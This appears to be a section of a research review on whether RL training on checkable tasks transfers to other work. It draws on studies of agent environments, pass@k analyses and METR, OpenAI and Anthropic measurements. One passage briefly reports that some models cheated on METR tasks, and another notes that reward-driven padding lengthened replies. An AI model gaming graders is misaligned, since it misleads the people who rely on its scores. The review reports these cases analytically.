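This appears to contradict the small gains that Xi and colleagues measured, most directly on a pair of environments that both studies used. Training in ALFWorld raised Xi's 7-billion-parameter model by 5.7 points on WebShop and lowered Liu's two versions by 19.2 and 7.8. But Liu's first version, which lost the most, had only just learned WebShop, in 20 steps, and a skill learned that recently may be easy to overwrite. The difference in model families could also matter, as it seemed to in the chat experiments.

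Liu and colleagues then asked why some training environments did less damage than others. They measured how much text an agent has to read at each step and how many steps its attempts take. They limited attempts to 50 steps and counted every failed attempt as 50. The table covers the version trained on demonstrations, and its last two columns are averages over the other three environments, calculated from the paper's scores.

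| Training environment | Text per observation (characters) | Average attempt (steps) | Change in unfamiliar environments (points) | Same, with irrelevant text added in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 | not tested |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 | −2.5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 | −0.3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 | −5.5 |

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which combine plenty of text with long attempts, did the least harm. WebShop has short attempts, and ALFWorld has little text. Realism didn't help. The agent scored 13.0% on SciWorld's laboratory tasks after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, and 10.0% after training on ALFWorld's household chores, even though chores and lab work both involve handling objects in rooms. Both scores were below the 18.0% from before training.

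Four environments are too few to establish a pattern with two variables, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative. They also tested a simpler explanation, that an agent forgets more the more it learns. They trained an agent in Sokoban for twice as long, until it had improved more there than another agent had in ALFWorld. The Sokoban agent's scores elsewhere still ranked above those of the ALFWorld agent.

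They also changed the amount of text directly by inserting details irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor displaying a random shopping page, in half of the training attempts. This technique, state randomisation, does not change the task or its reward. Combined success in unfamiliar environments was 33.4% higher than without it for agents trained in WebShop, 7.0% higher for ALFWorld and 5.7% higher for Sokoban. As the last column of the table shows, it undid nearly all the harm from WebShop training and a smaller part of the harm from ALFWorld and Sokoban training. No agent did better on average in unfamiliar environments than before training.

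The extra text helped most in WebShop, which already had twice as much text as ALFWorld. This doesn't fit the explanation very well. If ALFWorld's problem were too little text, the extra text should have helped most there. Perhaps the irrelevant details make it harder for an agent to rely on fixed patterns on the page, whatever the amount of text.

Reasoning step by step before each action also protected the agents' performance in unfamiliar environments. An agent trained in ALFWorld without this reasoning improved slightly more than one that reasoned at the household chores it was trained on (by 51.2 points against 47.2), but its WebShop score fell to 0.8%, compared with 15.2% for the agent that reasoned.

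Learning from demonstrations beforehand preserved performance in the environments they covered, but seems to have made things worse in Sokoban, which they didn't cover. After Sokoban training, the version with demonstrations scored 34.0% on WebShop, while the other version had dropped from 34.4% to 15.0%. Training in WebShop left the first version's Sokoban score unchanged at about 12.5% and cut the second version's from 14.1% to 9.0%. Surge's imitation stage covered a much wider range of work, which may be one reason its model kept its abilities elsewhere.

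### Better checks and connected tasks

Training with faulty checks can teach agents habits that don't transfer to other environments. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic command-line environments, and found at least one defect in more than 60% of them, such as a weak test or a test that didn't match the instructions. The paper's training recipe, River, discards defective environments and those that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two tries. It also applies a small reward penalty to steps in which the agent repeats itself without making progress.

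River increased the gain from RL by 106% on average on Terminal-Bench-Lite and by 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, using fewer than 30% of TMax's environments. These percentages are relative to the gain from ordinary training, so if that gain were 5 points, a 106% increase would make it 10.3 points.

Yao and colleagues think that RL mainly teaches an agent to combine skills it already has, such as looking around before acting, checking a result before declaring success, and dropping an approach that isn't working. In their records, behaviors like these predicted whether an attempt would succeed with an accuracy of 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.55 for the presence of particular skills, such as handling a certain tool. Surge interprets its own records similarly. However, this evidence is correlational, and an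 agent may check its work more calmly on tasks that are going well anyway.

If River's recipe works because reliable checks reinforce good habits, it should work less well on tasks without them, where developers would be reinforcing habits with a noisier signal.

Agents seem to learn more from tasks that connect several environments than from tasks in separate ones. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) generated tasks such as booking a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's address, and used programs to check the outcome in every service involved. After training on 2,954 examples, Qwen3-8B improved on three outside benchmarks: from 1.7% to 10.8% on DeepPlanning (shopping plans with constraints), from 7.0% to 14.0% on VitaBench (coordinating everyday services) and from 14.4% to 23.6% on Claw-Eval (general assistant work). It improved only slightly on τ²-Bench, from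 11.5% to 12.3%.

To isolate the effect of connected tasks, Yu and colleagues ran RL on single-environment tasks from the same starting point. The resulting agent scored 15.4% on Claw-Eval, compared with 20.0% for one trained on connected tasks, and its τ²-Bench score fell below the base model's. The agents trained on connected tasks were better at using the output of one tool in a later step. They also gained 16 points on pairs of services that no training task had combined, compared with 28 on pairs they had practised. The individual services were familiar, however, so this shows that an agent can recombine what it knows, which is easier than handling a new service.

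### Why larger models did better

Two studies with larger models support Surge's finding that agent training can help beyond its own tasks. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), also from Surge, built a simulated customer-support desk for an online seller of PC parts, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. It trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 support tasks. The reward came from a language model instead of a program, and the model scored each final reply against a rubric of factual criteria written by experts.

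The pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 held-back support tasks and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon. The model solved 19 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks in all three attempts, up from 10. Toolathlon includes jobs far from customer support, such as managing servers and grading coursework. But Mehta and colleagues give scores by category only for the trained model, so it is unclear whether the distant categories improved as much as the online-shop ones.

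*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages and tested it before and after each one. In the stage for general tool use, the agent practised about 2,000 tasks in synthetic business environments, with a program checking the database at the end. Its score rose from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on the retail part of τ²-Bench. Nothing the team monitored got worse, and scores rose by 3.0 points on graduate-level science questions and 2.2 on competitive programming, though the agent practised neither in that stage.

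The next stage trained the agent on software tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, rose from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model scored 65.6% again, so later training may have erased the gain. After the software stage, Chang and colleagues also tested math and instruction following, which changed by less than half a point, and competitive programming, which improved. They didn't repeat the tests of business tool use, so they didn't measure transfer from code to office work, although the order of the training stages would have allowed it.

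Several differences could explain why these models gained outside their training while the ones in simulated worlds mostly didn't:

- They are at least 13 times larger than the models Xi and Liu used. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model in *CrossEnv* also improved on outside tests.
- Their new tasks were less foreign. Customer support, shopping and office work all involve looking things up, calling tools in a standard format and respecting rules, while ALFWorld and Sokoban have almost nothing in common except that text describes them.
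- Surge and Amazon preceded RL with large or varied imitation stages. Corecraft is the exception, since Mehta and colleagues applied RL to a finished model.

Training in Corecraft, a single fictional company, still helped agents on Toolathlon. One environment may be enough if it contains many kinds of work.

Training on the parts of a job can match training on the whole job when the two are similar. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) contains artificial coding exercises, such as finding the right function in a large program or tracing what depends on a piece of code. After practising them, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model of the same size trained on SWE-Play, a set of tasks made for that benchmark, scored 31.2%. According to the summary of *Hybrid-Gym*, the exercises raised scores over the base model by 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 on a benchmark about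 writing tests and 5.1 on one about building software libraries. Relative to direct practice, this is the strongest transfer in any of these experiments, but all of it is within programming.

### The nearest thing to open-ended work

Amazon's model provides limited evidence about what happens to open-ended ability. Before its last training stage, it had learned by imitation and then through six stages of RL, mostly with rewards based on a program or an answer key. At that point, its win rate on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard was 38.6%, compared with 60.3% for the original developer's released version of the same base model. On the hard general prompts, it did much better than that version, winning 83.1% against 55.0%.

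Chang and colleagues didn't measure creative writing at any earlier stage, so this weakness might come from the imitation data or the base model rather than from training on checkable tasks. The final stage used a reward model and raised the score to 53.0%, still below the original developer's version. They also observed that replies had grown longer during imitation and outcome-based RL without becoming correspondingly more useful. Verifiers don't usually penalise padding, so the extra length is a plausible side effect of the reward. Language models judged these contests, so the same doubts apply to them as to the chat experiments.

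None of these studies directly tests the question by training an agent on coding and then having people grade its open-ended work. Surge's training went in the opposite direction, and the simulated worlds are unrelated to professional work. Amazon trained on code, but only language models scored the writing, and only after a further stage.

In such a test, experts would compare strategy memos or research plans without knowing which copy of the model had practised on code. They would have to guard against preferring longer answers, given what happened to Amazon's model. If experts preferred the code-trained agent's work 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If they preferred it 55% of the time, about 800 would be needed.

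One expert could make 800 comparisons, at an hour each, in less than half a year. The imitation stage of Amazon's model alone took about 160,000 GPU-hours, so the cost of graders doesn't explain why these groups didn't run the test.

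## Whether training adds skills or draws out existing ones

Some of the transfer in experiments so far came from models learning to use an ability they already had. The raw models that improved at chat after math training, for example, seem mostly to have learned to answer properly. If RLVR usually works this way, transfer should appear only where pretraining supplied the ability. If RLVR can also build new skills, the choice of training tasks matters more, and long training could take a model well past what it learned from text.

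*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes behaviour the model can already reach more reliable, from creation, which brings new behaviour within reach. Because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, researchers usually define "within reach" as what the model can produce within a given number of attempts.

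### What many attempts measure

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds. A problem that the model solves once in 100 tries has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@256 unchanged, the model probably got more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

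Training can also raise one and lower the other. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three questions and two imaginary models, which here stand for one model before and after training:

| Question | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
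| 3 | 50% | 0.3% | 100% | 54% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **60%** | **100%** | **85%** |

Real training can produce a milder version of this, because the model learns nothing from a hard problem if every attempt fails, while easier problems keep changing the weights it uses for everything. Kim and colleagues compared two Qwen models, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model and a 3-billion-parameter general one, with versions of each trained by RL. The smaller model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, went from 97.2% to 97.0%. Of the 18 problems it had solved one to four times in 256 attempts before training, it no longer solved three at all.

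### Counting problems gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released RLVR models with their starting models question by question. A question counted as gained if only the trained model solved it in any attempt, and as lost if only the starting model did. Most comparisons allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The tasks covered math, science, factual questions, code and logic puzzles, all with answers that a program or another model could check.

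| Model (parameters) | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-v2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1 (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1 (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion; math only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although the larger models changed little either way. Of the 48 questions ProRL-v2 gained, 39 were outside math, where the starting model had more left to learn.

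The accuracy gains were often much larger than these counts suggest. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first try, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question, so the improvement counts as elicitation by this measure, though a developer would value it highly. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested, so not all of its gains were elicitation.

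Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance during a single training run in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on 976 others. Before training, it solved 711 of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 passes through the training problems, it solved 38 of the 265 it had missed before, but no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

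Luck accounts for part of this. If a problem's true success rate never changes and the two batches of 256 attempts contain one correct answer between them, that answer falls in the later batch half the time, and the problem looks like a gain. If there are five correct answers, all of them fall in the later batch only 3% of the time. By that standard, 3 of the 38 gains and 32 of the 152 losses are unlikely to be luck.

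Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and that reflects its true success rate, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. On the two larger test sets, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the team updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above its starting level on the harder tests.

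They take this as evidence that RLVR expands what a model can do. But those updates only discouraged failed attempts, which might push a model to try more varied solutions without teaching it anything new.

### What changes inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for new skill in the internal states of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from RLVR training. They planted errors in correct solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's hidden states. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint (0.5 is chance), with no upward trend.

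The same method distinguished early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, with a score of 0.93, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. This is consistent with Huan and colleagues' finding that RL generally shifted hidden states less than imitation did.

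The test left little room for improvement, though. In a follow-up with more data, the classifiers reached 0.98 at the best layer, so the model already represented these errors almost perfectly. The earliest checkpoint also came after 200 steps of RL, so the test missed any change before then.

Training can improve a model's accuracy substantially while changing few of its choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but replaced its token with the RL-trained version's wherever the two models' first choices differed. RL had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of that gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

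Other habits were harder to copy. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%. The RL model had evidently learned when to pause. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly argues that base models can already reason and that training teaches them when to use each kind of reasoning step. It tests this with a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, using signals from a reasoning model to trigger each kind of step.

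### Where the studies conflict

Wu et al. and Chen et al. disagree mainly about interpretation, with Wu et al. emphasising the net loss and Chen et al. the gains it hides. Their models lost a similar number of problems for each one gained, 3.6 for ProRL-v2 and 4 for Chen et al.'s model.

Bangera and Gupta's results conflict with both, since pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. But that is a gain of three problems out of 128. Wu and colleagues found a net loss for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on harder math, which suggests that easy arithmetic had few rarely solved problems that the model could stop solving.

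A gain in pass@256 doesn't prove that training added a skill. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). Training that raised the rate from 0.5% to 5% could make a problem look newly solvable even though the model could already solve it occasionally.

### Learning from a stronger model

Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on the same problems by imitation and, separately, by RL. Imitation maintained or raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, on all six math tests, while RL lowered it on four. On one set of university-level problems, the RL model solved more on the first attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the imitation model solved more within 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%).

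Kim and colleagues suggest that imitation adds abilities only when the teacher supplies new knowledge. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 responses from its much larger R1 with one they trained on a teacher's solutions. They used only problems that their model could already solve sometimes. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek's model solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. Their model beat the untrained model when both had only a few attempts, but the untrained model caught up as the attempts increased.

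New knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model was also trained on at least 25 times as many responses. Broader coverage of math may also make models worse at open-ended work, just as it made Huan and colleagues' imitation-trained models much worse at several tasks outside math.

RL did more than teach the base model to repeat its own answers. When Kim and colleagues trained the base model on its own correct solutions, test accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Training it on the RL model's solutions raised accuracy by 11.6 points, even though those solutions were not longer and contained fewer words like "wait".

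### Building new skills from old parts

The best evidence that RL can add a skill comes from tasks designed to detect new skills. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for replacing strings of letters. They then used RL to reward it only for reducing a string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than the limit allowed. The model solved none of these problems in 1,024 attempts before RL, but afterward it solved some within 16 attempts by combining several rules into one valid step.

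The team repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, each within 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that it had neither seen demonstrated nor needed in training. These shortcuts are new procedures, although the token limit created unusually strong pressure to find them.

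This still depended on pretraining. Models that had seen the basic steps in long chains later formed shortcuts, while models that had seen the same share of steps without the chains did much worse. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly reports that RL taught models to combine remembered facts with new information in the prompt only if they had first mastered each skill separately.

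Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that reliably performed every component of a task could still fail to improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest amount of training on how to combine the components fixed this. Whether RL adds skills or draws them out therefore depends on which components the starting model has and whether it ever combines them by chance.

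### Long tasks and large agents

The two kinds of improvement are harder to separate on long tasks. If an agent must get 30 steps right in a row and each step succeeds 70% of the time, its chance of finishing is about 1 in 44,000, and its chance of finishing at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 0.6%. If each step becomes 90% reliable, the chance of finishing rises to 4% and pass@256 to nearly 100%. By the usual test, the agent has gained a new capability, though it could already do every step.

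Experiments with agents fit this only in part. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 problems where the second search depended on the result of the first, with 64 attempts at each. The trained agent solved five problems that it had failed before training, and failed one that it had solved. This difference could easily be chance, though Zhai and colleagues take it as real expansion of the agent's capabilities. Their analysis found that RL mostly shifted the agent towards strategies it already had.

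Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as attempts increased, on code, tool use, database queries and a grid game. But their individual steps were not uniformly better. In matching situations, the trained 4-billion-parameter agent chose the better next action only 47% of the time in coding and 43% in the game. Right after a planted mistake, it chose the better action about two thirds of the time, and it went on to finish 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. When the agents had few turns, its advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared.

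This supports the idea behind River that RL mainly teaches agents how to combine the skills they already have and when to use them. It also suggests that open-ended work will benefit less, since mistakes there are harder to notice.

Small math models are an uncertain guide to large agents. The Qwen math models had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that their pass@256 was already high, so they could lose more problems than they could gain. Chen's run lasted 140 steps, while leading developers train for much longer and on many kinds of task. Longer training might build more shortcuts like those in the circuit experiment, or it might narrow the model further, as training did in Chen's run. None of these studies checked which problems a model with more than 14 billion parameters gained or lost. They do show that even a much higher first-try score isn't evidence of a new skill.

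### Predictions for research and writing

If RLVR mostly draws out existing abilities, pretraining limits how much a model can improve. Practice on code could bring a model's first draft of a memo closer to the best drafts it could already write. The model's choice of experiments should improve less, because pretraining supplies few examples of how researchers choose them. Gains in both should level off as training continues, and a larger base model should be able to improve further before they do.

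If RLVR also builds skills, gains on open-ended work should keep growing with longer and more varied practice, but only where the verifiers test skills that the work requires. Research requires many of the skills practiced in coding, such as isolating the cause of a failure or changing one variable at a time, so an agent trained on code might learn to plan a sequence of experiments that its base model would never produce. Persuasive writing requires fewer of these skills, so it should gain less.

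In a direct test, experts would pick the best of 50 research plans from the base model and compare it with one plan from the trained model, with both plans unlabeled. If the base model's best plan is usually as good, training has mostly drawn out existing skills. Such training would still be useful, because no program can pick the best of 50 plans and few users would read them all. Any loss of variety from training would matter more to a research team that wants many different ideas and can test several of them.

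## Leading models on code quality and AI research

Leading commercial models have had far more training on checkable tasks than any model in these experiments. Outsiders can't attribute these models' gains to transfer, but any weakness that remains despite that training is informative. Code is a good place to look for such weaknesses because tests measure some of its qualities but not others.

### Working code that no project would accept

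METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes models that are now several generations old, but it measured both kinds of quality in the same code. METR asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make 18 changes that the maintainers of two large open-source projects had already made. Each change had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. METR then ran the maintainers' tests, which the agent had never seen. The agent's code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

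METR staff also read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged into the project's main code without substantial extra work. The table gives the share of attempts with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
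| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the core function, the attempts that passed had nearly the same faults as the ones that failed. This would be expected if practice with tests teaches an agent to pass tests without changing its other engineering habits, but four passing attempts are too few to establish that. Even if half of all passing attempts were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time.

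The faults were also fairly quick to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers took to write the change from scratch. These are rough guesses by METR staff, who weren't the maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic agent without much tuning.

Like other pass-or-fail grades, a verdict on merging can hide progress, and here one serious fault is enough to reject a change. Suppose a change has to meet five standards, and an agent meets each with the same probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all five is q⁵:

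| Chance of meeting each standard | Chance of meeting all five |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

An agent that improves from 30% to 50% on every standard gets hardly any more of its code merged, while a smaller improvement, from 80% to 95%, more than doubles the share merged. These figures assume that faults are independent, which real faults aren't, but the general pattern holds whenever one fault is enough for rejection. METR noticed that its agents made decent but incomplete progress on documentation and the other softer goals, and suggested that they might be improving at these as fast as at the core code, from a lower starting point.

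Staff opinion at Anthropic fits this pattern. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how much of its work the company gives to its models, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They judged it partly by whether another engineer could understand and build on it, which tests don't measure. Not all employees agreed, and Anthropic reports no measurement of readability. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

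If the staff are right, a quality that tests don't score caught up within about half a year. Either broad transfer or direct training on code reviewers' judgments would explain that. A company with thousands of reviewed changes a week could easily collect those judgments, but Anthropic doesn't describe the training.

### METR's longer tasks and its judgment tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons on 20 November with tasks that would take people much longer. Time horizons measure task length in human working time, and on the largely software tasks they were found to double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That growth over 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the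 two figures come from different sets of tasks. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

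Press reports differ on how poor the model-designed evaluations were. Newsroom America reported that METR employees considered none of them useful, while other coverage uses the phrase "borderline-useful". In neither account did a model produce an evaluation that METR would clearly have wanted to run.

Designing an evaluation is much like choosing the next experiment, since a design is only useful if its result would tell researchers something they want to know. Evaluation design also requires new ideas, so a model could do it badly because of poor judgment or poor invention. Scoring philosophical arguments helps separate the two, because the model only has to tell better arguments from worse ones. The model still fell short, which is some evidence that judgment lags behind coding. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the human scorers agree with one another. Philosophers often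 disagree, and a model could lose points for an unusual but defensible view.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Judging the work only as useful or not would hide some of that improvement, much as judging code only as mergeable or not did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models do badly on open-ended ones.

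In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a task that involved training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to edit the text. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

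The speed of the trend is better established than the length of any model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, and uses an estimate where nobody did. Counting failed human attempts raised model horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. It could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

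### OpenAI's research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained exercises, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers work that the company's own researchers hand to agents. OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

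One would expect the reverse if models did best on the tasks that are easiest to verify. Changes to code that serves a model are easy to check because the new version should give the same outputs as the old one, and anyone can measure its speed and memory use. Monitoring a training run takes more judgment because an odd bump in a curve may or may not matter, and it can take days to find out.

One explanation is that the familiarity and complexity of the two jobs matter more than whether a check exists. Most monitoring consists of recognising familiar signs of trouble, such as a crashed machine or a loss that stops falling, and an agent can do that without new ideas. Serving code has to work with particular hardware and many other parts of a large system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the failures as complex coding tasks.

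Another explanation still gives verification a role. Greenblatt argued that checks help mainly when they are run during the work. A fault in serving code may appear only under real traffic on hundreds of chips, where an agent isn't free to experiment, so the company can check the code but the agent hardly can while working on it.

The 79% may also be too high because monitoring is hard to verify. An agent that misses a subtle problem gives the same report as an agent watching a healthy run, so the miss looks like a success unless somebody later traces the problem back. Failures in serving code are easier to notice because wrong code tends to crash or run slowly. Reported success rates are generally more likely to be too high for hard-to-verify work than for code.

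The improvement from 23% to 46% has a different bias. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably hand over harder ones as they come to trust the agents, which would make progress look slower than it is.

### A search for what makes tasks easy for agents

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for the causes of this unevenness more systematically. It tested whether particular features of a task explain why models find it easier or harder than its length suggests. The measure, for each task and model, is

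residual = actual success rate − success rate that the model's time-horizon curve predicts

Suppose a model's curve gives it a 60% chance of success on a task that takes people four hours. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the residual is +0.30, and the task is easier for the model than for people. The analysis averaged residuals over four models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 then rated each task on about 25 features from inside the task's environment. These included whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task needed new ideas, and whether it resembled tasks developers probably train on.

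The three features that the author had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, and one was the opposite of what the author expected. Among the wider set, only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction. It was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures.

Every task in the set has an automatic grader, so the analysis couldn't compare checkable work with uncheckable work and doesn't show that verifiability is unimportant. The tasks did vary in how well an agent could check itself along the way, the factor Greenblatt emphasises, and the lack of a signal there is slight evidence against his view. The author still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and attributes most of the null result to the method. GPT-5.4 gave yes-or-no ratings for features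 that come in degrees, and models that cheated scored 0 even on tasks they could have solved honestly.

The author guesses that agents' performance on software tasks depends on how close a task is to the training data and whether an agent can improve its answer in small steps, each raising a score it can see. METR had offered similar explanations for why agents did better on MirrorCode, another set of software tasks, than on its usual ones. It suggested that either MirrorCode's precise specifications helped or companies had already trained on similar tasks. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies build training tasks where checking is easy, so tasks with good checks also tend to be familiar.

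### Vague requests at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are stronger evidence that agents are getting good at open-ended work. The company sorts its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into four levels of difficulty. The hardest level is open-ended problems, where there is no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

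A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The measure therefore depends on users noticing mistakes, and a session in which an engineer accepts a wrong diagnosis counts as a success. Anthropic also warns that changes in the kind of work people bring can shift the success rate in the short term.

A task can be open-ended in Anthropic's sense and still be easy to verify. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The request was vague, but once Claude had an answer, anyone could check it by turning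 the flag off.

Much of the 50-point gain may therefore come from agents learning to turn a vague request into a series of checks. That would be valuable transfer to any job where the agent can find or build a check. It wouldn't help much with deciding what a team should build next quarter, which Anthropic gives as a typical question for its most senior staff. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment when it has to choose goals, in both engineering and research.

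### Choosing the next step

Another of Anthropic's measurements comes closer to testing how well models choose experiments. Anthropic searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments where the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each one what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

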